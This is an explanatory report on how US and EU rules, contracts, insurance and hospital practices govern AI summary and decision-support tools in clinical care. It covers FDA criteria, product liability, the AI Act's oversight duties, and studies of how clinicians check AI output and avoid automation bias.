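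The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and can require evidence of safety and effectiveness before a company sells one. In 2016, Congress excluded certain software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, final guidance issued in January 2026. The guidance isn't legally binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency plans to regulate.

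To stay outside device regulation under this exclusion, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as repeated readings from a monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a discharge summary.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
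4. It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

On the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, identify the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how it works and how it performed in studies. The output should also show the user any missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. The agency doesn't require this exact approach, but any approach must make independent review possible.

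Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the user probably won't have time to review anything. The FDA's 2022 guidance had put this limit under the third criterion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the move didn't change the FDA's overall approach, and that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

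The FDA has relaxed its position on software that offers only one recommendation. It now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that the looser rules make safety research on these tools more urgent.

A weakness of the fourth criterion is that it covers what the developer intends and makes possible, not what users do, so a tool with excellent citations could meet it even if nobody opens them. The FDA justifies its rule on urgent decisions by citing automation bias, but people with plenty of time also over-rely on software.

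### Summaries, risk scores and coordinators' tools

The table applies the criteria to the kinds of tools hospitals use. The classifications are inferences from the FDA's examples and definitions, not rulings on particular products.

| Tool | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of notes and test results, with sources | Outside device regulation | The user can review the sources |
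| Alert for sepsis or sudden deterioration | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Score for the risk of admission within six months | Unclear | It may not be urgent, but users must be able to see its basis |
| Checklist of documents for a transplant file | Outside device regulation | It gives no advice about care |
| Treatment advice for a coordinator with no licence or certification | Device | She isn't a health care professional under the FDA's definition |

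The FDA lists patient data summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion. Whether a summary meets the first criterion depends partly on how frequent the measurements are. The FDA accepts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel, but treats software that analyses a series of heart-damage tests over 24 hours as a device. A summary of the kidney patient's clinic results over ten years would probably meet the first criterion, because those are separate measurements taken far apart.

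Omissions are a bigger problem. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that don't leave out material information. A tool that gives treatment advice but skips scanned pages without notifying the user would have trouble meeting that standard. It is less clear how the standard applies to a summary that makes no recommendation, since the fourth criterion is about reviewing the basis for recommendations.

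Live risk scores are more likely to count as devices. One FDA example, which fails all four criteria, is software that takes hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings from the EHR and alerts staff when a patient is deteriorating. For slower predictions, regulation depends on how far ahead the tool predicts. The FDA doesn't plan to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates someone's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from suitable data, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

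Duly's score, which predicts admissions over six months, looks closer to the first of these. But the FDA's examples of devices also include a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, with no time limit given. A score that shows only a number could also count as a device whatever period it covers. The FDA classifies a non-urgent tool for following up mammograms as a device partly because users can't tell which facts influenced its advice.

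The user's qualifications matter when a tool is meant for care coordinators. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone with a licence, registration or certification to provide health care, including registered nurses and clinical social workers. Many coordinators meet this definition, but a case manager without such a credential doesn't. Even a registered nurse might be unable to review a recommendation based on a heart measurement she isn't trained to interpret.

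Software that assesses patients for transfer is another borderline case. The FDA treats software as a device if it determines whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist centre. Stanford's automation identifies patients who are well enough to move to a less intensive unit. Those transfers are far less urgent, but a hospital short of beds might still expect an answer within minutes.

Developers can still be sued over software that falls outside FDA regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. Makers of devices that reach the market by easier routes get much less protection, and developers of software outside device regulation get none from this rule.

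### State laws

Several states have added their own rules. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they act within their licence and review the records the AI creates. Practitioners must also tell patients that they use AI. The law doesn't require hospitals to give practitioners time for the review.

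Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label messages about clinical information that generative AI writes to patients, and to tell the patients how to reach a person. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. A nurse coordinator could therefore check AI-written discharge instructions and send them without the label, but a coordinator with no licence or certification could not. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

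Colorado's AI Act would require organisations that use AI in important health care decisions to take reasonable care against discrimination. Its start date has moved more than once during debate, and Etkin and Joralemon gave it as 30 June 2026. Such a law could matter if a tool recommended fewer patients from one ethnic group for a care programme, but it wouldn't help a patient whose summary left out a transfusion.

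### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product. After a correction in May 2026, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines products as goods or electricity and leaves the position of stand-alone software uncertain.

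Under the new directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider the product's instructions and its foreseeable use. In a case about a summary tool, the developer could point to its instruction to verify the output, and the patient could reply that everyone knows busy clinicians often don't.

Patients normally still have to prove the defect, their injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if the patient has a plausible claim, and must presume a defect if the developer doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

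Under the EU rule, a clinician's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. If a patient suffers €1 million of harm, and a court attributes 20% of it to a defective summary and 80% to a doctor who failed to check that summary, the patient can claim the full €1 million from the developer. The developer may then seek a contribution from the doctor's employer under national law. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would pay the equivalent of €200,000. Having a clinician check the system's output therefore protects a developer much less under the EU rule.

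In most countries, developers can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough to discover the defect. This defence would be hard to use for omissions and misread doses, because researchers have already published examples of both. Developers remain responsible for faults in software updates that they control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

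EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had prepared drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. In a country that misses the deadline, patients generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

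National laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft doesn't allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany's does. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make the presumptions easier for patients to use.

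In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for people suing over someone's fault in making or using AI. It would have helped them obtain evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output or failure. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients therefore get help with proof when they sue a developer, but must rely on national negligence law when they sue a hospital that only used the tool. This could lead more patients to sue developers, even when the hospital made the worse mistake.

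### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. The strictest apply to high-risk systems and fall on providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it in their work. A provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or stop it. A hospital that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor how the system performs.

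These duties would address some of the problems described earlier. A coordinator who can't pause a transfer lacks the authority to oversee a transfer tool, and a doctor with no time to check may lack the necessary support. But no court has yet decided how much time is enough. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* also warns that doctors will find it hard to recognise errors in systems whose reasoning they can't follow.

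None of the high-risk duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

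The same regulation weakened the AI literacy duty, which already applied. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A hospital could probably comply with a short course like Duke's 11-minute one, if it suited the staff and the tool.

A record summary counts as high-risk under the AI Act mainly if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the vast majority of AI devices need this assessment, and the industry failed to win an exemption from the Act. Under European device rules, software that only stores records or does simple searches isn't a device, while software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs outside assessment. An LLM summary falls between these, and its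 classification depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A live deterioration score would almost certainly be high-risk.

### How contracts and insurance move the cost

A patient's claim determines who must compensate the patient, but hospitals and vendors often agree by contract who will finally bear the cost. In a disclaimer, the vendor states that clinicians make all medical decisions or that it doesn't promise accurate output. A liability cap limits how much the hospital can recover from the vendor. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other.

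Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and holds the hospital and the vendor equally at fault, so each owes $1 million. Their contract caps the vendor's share at one year's fees, $300,000, and the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor for anything above that. The vendor then pays $300,000 and the hospital pays $1.7 million. The hospital's insurance might cover its own $1 million share but exclude liabilities it took on only by contract. In that case, the hospital would have to pay the other $700,000 itself.

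The patient didn't sign this contract, so the cap doesn't normally limit the patient's claim. The EU directive explicitly bars companies from excluding or limiting their liability to an injured person, though they can still divide the cost among themselves. In the *Sampson* case in Alabama, the developer's licence helped it in another way, by leaving medical decisions to doctors.

Hospitals may therefore gain more from negotiating specific terms than from relying on a general promise of safety. A useful contract would require the vendor to report known faults, give notice before changing the language model, and supply the records needed to defend a claim. It would also remove the cap on liability for faults the vendor concealed. Reed Smith advises companies to check who is responsible for safety updates, and whether their insurance for product liability, cyber incidents and technology errors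 covers the new risks.

Malpractice insurance covers professional care, while technology insurance covers faults in software that a company supplies, so gaps between the policies are likely. An insurer could argue that a wrong AI summary belongs under the other policy. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies don't normally cover malpractice, so the change probably matters more to developers than to doctors.

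### When the hospital is also the developer

Stanford, Duke and the Brussels hospital built their own tools, so no outside vendor is responsible for the finished product. Each institution must answer for its tool's design, testing and warnings, as well as for how staff use it. Each also knows more about its tool's errors than an ordinary buyer would, which could help a patient's claim.

American courts generally treat hospitals as service providers, not as sellers of the products they use in treatment. A patient harmed by ChatEHR at Stanford would therefore probably have to prove negligence. If Stanford licensed ChatEHR to other hospitals, it would look much more like a manufacturer. Stanford's malpractice policy might not cover that business, and the other hospitals would want their own warnings and indemnities.

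FDA rules don't exempt a tool just because a hospital wrote it. A practitioner who makes a device solely for her own practice doesn't have to register with the agency, but it is unclear how far this exemption applies to a hospital with thousands of users. Under the four criteria, a summary tool built by a hospital may fall outside device regulation, but a sepsis alert probably would not.

The EU directive is stricter, because it counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. It applies only if the hospital put the product into service in the course of a commercial activity, though the hospital need not have charged for it. A private hospital would probably meet this condition, but courts may have to decide whether a publicly funded one does. A hospital can also become the manufacturer of a bought tool by modifying it substantially without the vendor's consent. Changing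 a search window might not be enough, but turning a summary tool into one that recommends treatment could be.

The company that supplies the language model may also be liable, because under the directive the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. But the supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the hospital's design or instructions. If a model misread a dose, the supplier and the hospital would argue about whether the model was defective or the hospital should have instructed it to copy doses word for word, as Duke eventually did.

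Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a hospital that builds a high-risk tool will usually be both its provider and its deployer. It will need a written agreement with the model company specifying the information, technical access and help the company must supply. Some tools built in-house may avoid these duties, because European device rules waive outside assessment for certain software that a hospital makes and uses only for itself. Patients would then depend mostly on the hospital's own tests, and the staff who run those tests may work for the managers who want to launch the tool.

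## Keeping human checking real

Stanford and Duke both tell users to check the output of their summary tools before relying on it. Hospitals can encourage checking by changing what the screen shows, keeping staff in practice, and controlling which prompts reach many users. Researchers have tested several screen designs but have hardly tested the other two measures.

### Links to the source

When a summary links a claim to a ten-page note, the user still has to search the note. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested software that links to the matching sentence. When a user clicks a sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it with the matching sentence highlighted. Forty-six medical students, residents and senior physicians tried it on two invented charts and gave it an average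 usability score of 86 out of 100. Two of the three authors work for the vendor, and the paper has no data on how many sentences people clicked or whether they caught any errors.

The software finds the matching sentence by comparing meanings, and it counts the match as verified if the similarity score is 0.70 or more. But two sentences can score high and still contradict each other. "Moderate aortic stenosis" would probably score well above 0.70 against "severe aortic stenosis", so the software could count the San Diego error as verified.

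*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the model must quote the record word for word. Its "certified claim rate" is the share of all claims that are fully supported by quotations that appear in the record. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims and 18 have one quotation each. If two of those quotations don't appear in the record and three others are relevant but don't fully support their claims, the certified claim rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%. A hospital that counted only citations would report 90%.

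An LLM decides whether the quotations support each claim, and it can be wrong. When Gao and colleagues checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand, the record supported 11 of the 17 that their automated judge had marked as unsupported. All 170 claims it had accepted were correct. A judge like this is useful for finding claims that a person should check, but it would produce many false alarms.

### How often people open the source

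No known published study reports how often clinicians open the sources behind a live patient summary. Yeh and colleagues describe logs that store every response to a saved prompt with its citations, but they don't report how often users open a citation.

In a Wolters Kluwer survey, *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of clinicians said they verify AI output, mostly by consulting trusted databases or clicking on citations. Wolters Kluwer sells one of those databases, and clinicians may overstate how often they check.

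The closest behavioural evidence comes from *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of an AI tool for kidney and pregnancy care. In screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians, the seniors explored the underlying data significantly more. Three juniors are too few to generalise from, but the result fits the earlier evidence that experienced clinicians rely on AI less.

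Hospitals could measure how often people check the tool's answers. If Duke recorded each time a user opened a citation, it could compare doctors with nurses, and a user's first month with their sixth. A steady fall in opened citations would suggest that people were checking less as they got used to the tool.

### Dates, gaps and likely omissions

A summary could begin by stating what it covers, such as "Notes and results from the last two years. Scanned documents were not searched." This one line on the screen could alert the coordinator that an eight-year-old transfusion might be missing. A date beside each finding would help her notice that a heart scan is old.

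No trials seem to have tested whether such notices change what users do. People could easily stop reading a warning that appears on every summary. It might work better if it appeared only when the search was too narrow for the task, such as a search covering only two years of records for a transplant file. The software also can't list a source it has no record of.

Software such as OmitEHR can suggest specific facts that a summary may have missed. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a similar system that also aims to limit how many omissions it fails to show. It shows the user each source sentence that passes one threshold for importance and another for how likely it is that the summary left it out. The team chose the thresholds by measuring this loss on labelled examples:

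omission loss = true omissions the system doesn't show / all true omissions

The target was an average loss of no more than 15% across similar documents, with 95% confidence. A hospital would have to label at least 19 of its own documents to set the thresholds for this target.

In a small randomised test, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, 37 of them with CARE. They noticed 50.4% of the true omissions when working without CARE, and either found or were shown 79.0% when using it. Reviews took just over 11 minutes in both cases.

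This is promising, but in an automated count, the clinicians' edits reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE. CARE also flags false statements, but clinicians corrected flagged and unflagged ones at similar rates. The results also depend on how accurately GPT-5 identified real omissions.

CARE also gives users a lot to read when records are long. In one set of discharge records averaging 359 sentences, it had to show 236 of them to meet its target. A hospital could choose a looser target and show fewer sentences, but users would miss more.

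### Asking for the user's view first

Users who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the order matters. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two, and could revise their answers.

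Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. This difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 higher). The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI, using only conventional resources such as medical databases and Google.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect patients most directly. Its members took about a minute less per case, though this difference could also be due to chance.

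The trial gives no reason to think that answering before seeing the AI's output makes diagnoses more accurate when the AI is good. This AI scored 87% alone, and the researchers planted no errors. Answering first should help most when the AI is wrong, which the trial wasn't designed to test. Even with this AI, seeing its output after answering lowered physicians' scores on the diagnosis and next steps in 12 of 146 cases and raised them in 52.

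The physicians also influenced the AI, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. Developers could avoid this by having the AI answer before it receives the physician's view.

A doctor who has never met the patient can't record a view of the history before reading the summary, but she can decide in advance what she needs to know. For example, a transplant coordinator could get a checklist with a space for each required item, including past transfusions, before opening the summary. An empty space might prompt her to search for a missing item that she might not notice was absent from a well-written paragraph. This idea also needs testing.

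### Withholding uncertain outputs

Software could hide outputs that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians decided how to treat patients struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these.

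Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced predictions likely to be harmful with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. Clinicians in this group had to confirm they understood that the message was not an assessment of the patient.

The table shows the results for the conditions whose predictions the system would withhold.

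| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians still missed conditions about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean the patient didn't have the condition. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the other conditions.

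The rate of missed conditions was 13 percentage points higher under withholding than without AI among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, but only 2 points higher among those who had. The study was too small to compare the groups reliably, but the pattern suggests that experience or training might help.

A real system would probably do worse at choosing which predictions to withhold, because it would have to estimate which ones were wrong. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to identify wrong predictions, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct.

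Withholding an uncertain sentence is riskier in a patient summary, because it leaves out information about the patient. If two notes conflict about a transfusion, the software should probably flag the conflict and link to both notes.

### Practice without AI

No measure is known to prevent deskilling among clinicians who use AI. The usual proposals are regular work without AI, simulations, rehearsed outages, supervised training and periodic tests.

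Regular practice by hand need not take much time. A coordinator who prepares 50 files a month and does five of them without Scout would spend about 18 extra minutes a month, based on the average times in Scout's randomised trial. But nobody knows whether five files are enough to maintain the skill. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days, and their unaided detection rate still fell, though AI may not have been the cause.

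Simulations with planted errors could train people to catch the tool's mistakes. For example, a training chart might include a scanned page recording a transfusion that the summary omits. Some of the summaries should be correct, because otherwise a person who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Airport security software similarly adds images of fake weapons to real baggage scans and then notifies the screener. A hospital couldn't safely put false facts into a real patient's summary, so it would need separate training records. The trials with planted errors described earlier measured how often physicians were misled, but didn't test whether repeated practice helps.

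A hospital could rehearse an outage by switching off the AI tool on one ward for a shift, with extra staff present. This would show whether enough people can still put a file together by hand. Switching off the whole EHR would test different skills, such as taking a history and handing over on paper, but it would cost more and disrupt care more. Neither rehearsal would show how well staff catch errors while the tool is working.

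Trainees could prepare their first files by hand, then compare them with Scout's versions alongside a supervisor. Once they could explain the differences, they could start from Scout's version while the supervisor checked a sample. The main drawback is that this takes supervisors' time, which is often scarce.

Periodic tests are more informative about groups than individuals. If a coordinator went from finding 90% of important facts to finding 80%, she would average 16 out of 20 on a test instead of 18, a difference that could easily be luck. If 30 coordinators declined by the same amount, together they would average 480 out of 600 instead of 540, which would be hard to explain by luck.

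Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. Since 2019, it has required airline pilots to practice manual tasks in simulators, including arrivals, departures, and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Pilots must also complete three takeoffs and landings every 90 days and pass regular proficiency checks. Clinicians who use summary tools have no comparable requirement.

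Manual flying practice may not preserve every skill a pilot needs. A 2014 study by Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If clinicians and care coordinators are similar, they might easily go back to clicking through tabs but struggle to notice what a file lacks. Their practice should therefore focus on finding scattered facts and judging whether the file is complete.

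### Duke's approval stages

At Duke, any Scout user can save a prompt for reuse. Duke requires more evidence as the number of people using the prompt grows.

| Stage | Users | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | No extra evidence, but the user checks every output |
| Trial | About 1–5 | Over 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases |
| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, including for safety, plus teaching material and central review |
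| Duke Approved | All eligible users | Governance approval and continuing automated checks |

By August 2026, users had saved 752 prompts and run them 15,322 times. Two of those prompts had received approval for the whole health system. Yeh and colleagues argue against restricting who can write prompts, because restrictions led staff to keep prompts in personal documents outside Duke's oversight.

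This system puts the most effort into prompts that could affect the most patients, but the early tests are small. If reviewers pass or fail each case, a prompt that fails in one case out of five still has a 33% chance of passing all five cases in a test. Even 30 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The team says nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

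Saved prompts also account for only 19% of Scout tasks. For the rest, patients depend on Scout's general safeguards and the user's checking.

Of the 2,671 clinicians who had finished Duke's required 11-minute course by 6 August, 77.9% had used Scout. This suggests the course didn't deter many of them, but it doesn't show that it made them check more carefully. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, even 20 hours of AI training didn't prevent physicians from being misled.

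Duke's logs may be more useful when something goes wrong. Each saved prompt has an identifier, and Duke records every run with its response and citations. If developers find a fault, they can identify the users it may have affected and ask them to recheck the patients involved, even if no user noticed the fault. In Scout's pilot, users rated only 4.2% of responses, so a hospital that waited for complaints could miss many faults.

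Reviewers also need to agree on what a good output is. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a standard that requires AI-drafted notes to be complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented content. NYU Langone plans a randomised trial of the drafting tool's effect on note quality and charting time.

### What accreditors and professional bodies ask for

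The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up governance, test tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality, train staff and report safety events confidentially. Duke's stages and logs fit this approach well. But the guidance doesn't specify how much of a summary a clinician should check or how much time a hospital should allow for it.

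The American College of Physicians stated in 2024 that AI should complement physicians' decision-making, not replace it. The principle is reasonable, but a hospital could endorse it without giving staff more time to check patient charts.

### How much to check

People can't check everything, so they need to know when a check is worth the time. A simple rule is to check if

p × d × H > C

p is the chance that the output contains an error that matters, d is the chance that the check finds it, H is the average harm avoided by finding it, and C is the cost of the time spent checking. This resembles Judge Hand's formula, but it also accounts for checks that miss the error.

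The table applies the rule to a summary for a routine visit and to a transfer like that of the woman with pneumonia. All the numbers are assumptions, including a cost of $3 a minute for the physician's time.

| Check | p | d | H | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim in a routine visit summary | 2% | 80% | $400 | $6.40 | $18 (6 minutes) |
| Only medications and allergies in that summary | 1% | 90% | $600 | $5.40 | $3 (1 minute) |
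| Latest observations before a transfer | 1% | 90% | $10,000 | $90 | $6 (2 minutes) |

On these assumptions, the physician should check the medications and allergies before the routine visit, but not every claim. She should always check the latest observations before a transfer. That check costs $6 and would be worth $9 even if relevant errors were ten times rarer.

Hospitals can use evidence about where errors occur to choose what staff should check. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes, found that most of the important failures involved allergies and medications, physical examinations, the patient's identity or the diagnosis. It also warns about notes that record a proposed test or prescription as already done. Summaries of patient records may fail in other places, so hospitals should count the errors their own tools make.

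The type of check also matters under this rule. Opening citations has almost no chance of revealing a missing transfusion, so d is close to zero however long the coordinator spends on it. She would do better to ask the patient or search for transfusions directly. If her skills decline, d will fall for those checks too.

The chance of an error can also change. *One note in three* quotes delegates at a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator, who warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Checking less may be sensible for an individual, but if everyone does it, nobody may notice when a new version of the model is worse than the last. Hospitals therefore need to keep checking a random sample of outputs, even when individual users need not check under the rule.

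### When checking cancels the time saved

A common objection to human checking is that it takes as long as doing the work by hand. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) supports this. Three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports for 24 cases, and their review time didn't fall, because they still had to verify everything.

Scout saved about 3.6 minutes per task in its trial, even though Gao and colleagues asked participants to verify their work. The trial didn't measure how much participants checked, so some may have checked very little. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* also reports a pilot in which physicians who relied on source-linked summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy.

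The objection is probably right about checking every claim. Duke's team checked 187 claims from five outputs, an average of about 37 each. If opening and reading each source took ten seconds, checking all 37 would add about six minutes, more than Scout saved.

Checking only the six claims that matter most for the decision would take one minute, leaving about 2.6 of the 3.6 minutes saved. Searching directly for a fact that might be missing would take some of the remaining time. Hospitals should therefore plan workloads around the time left after these checks, not the full 3.6 minutes.
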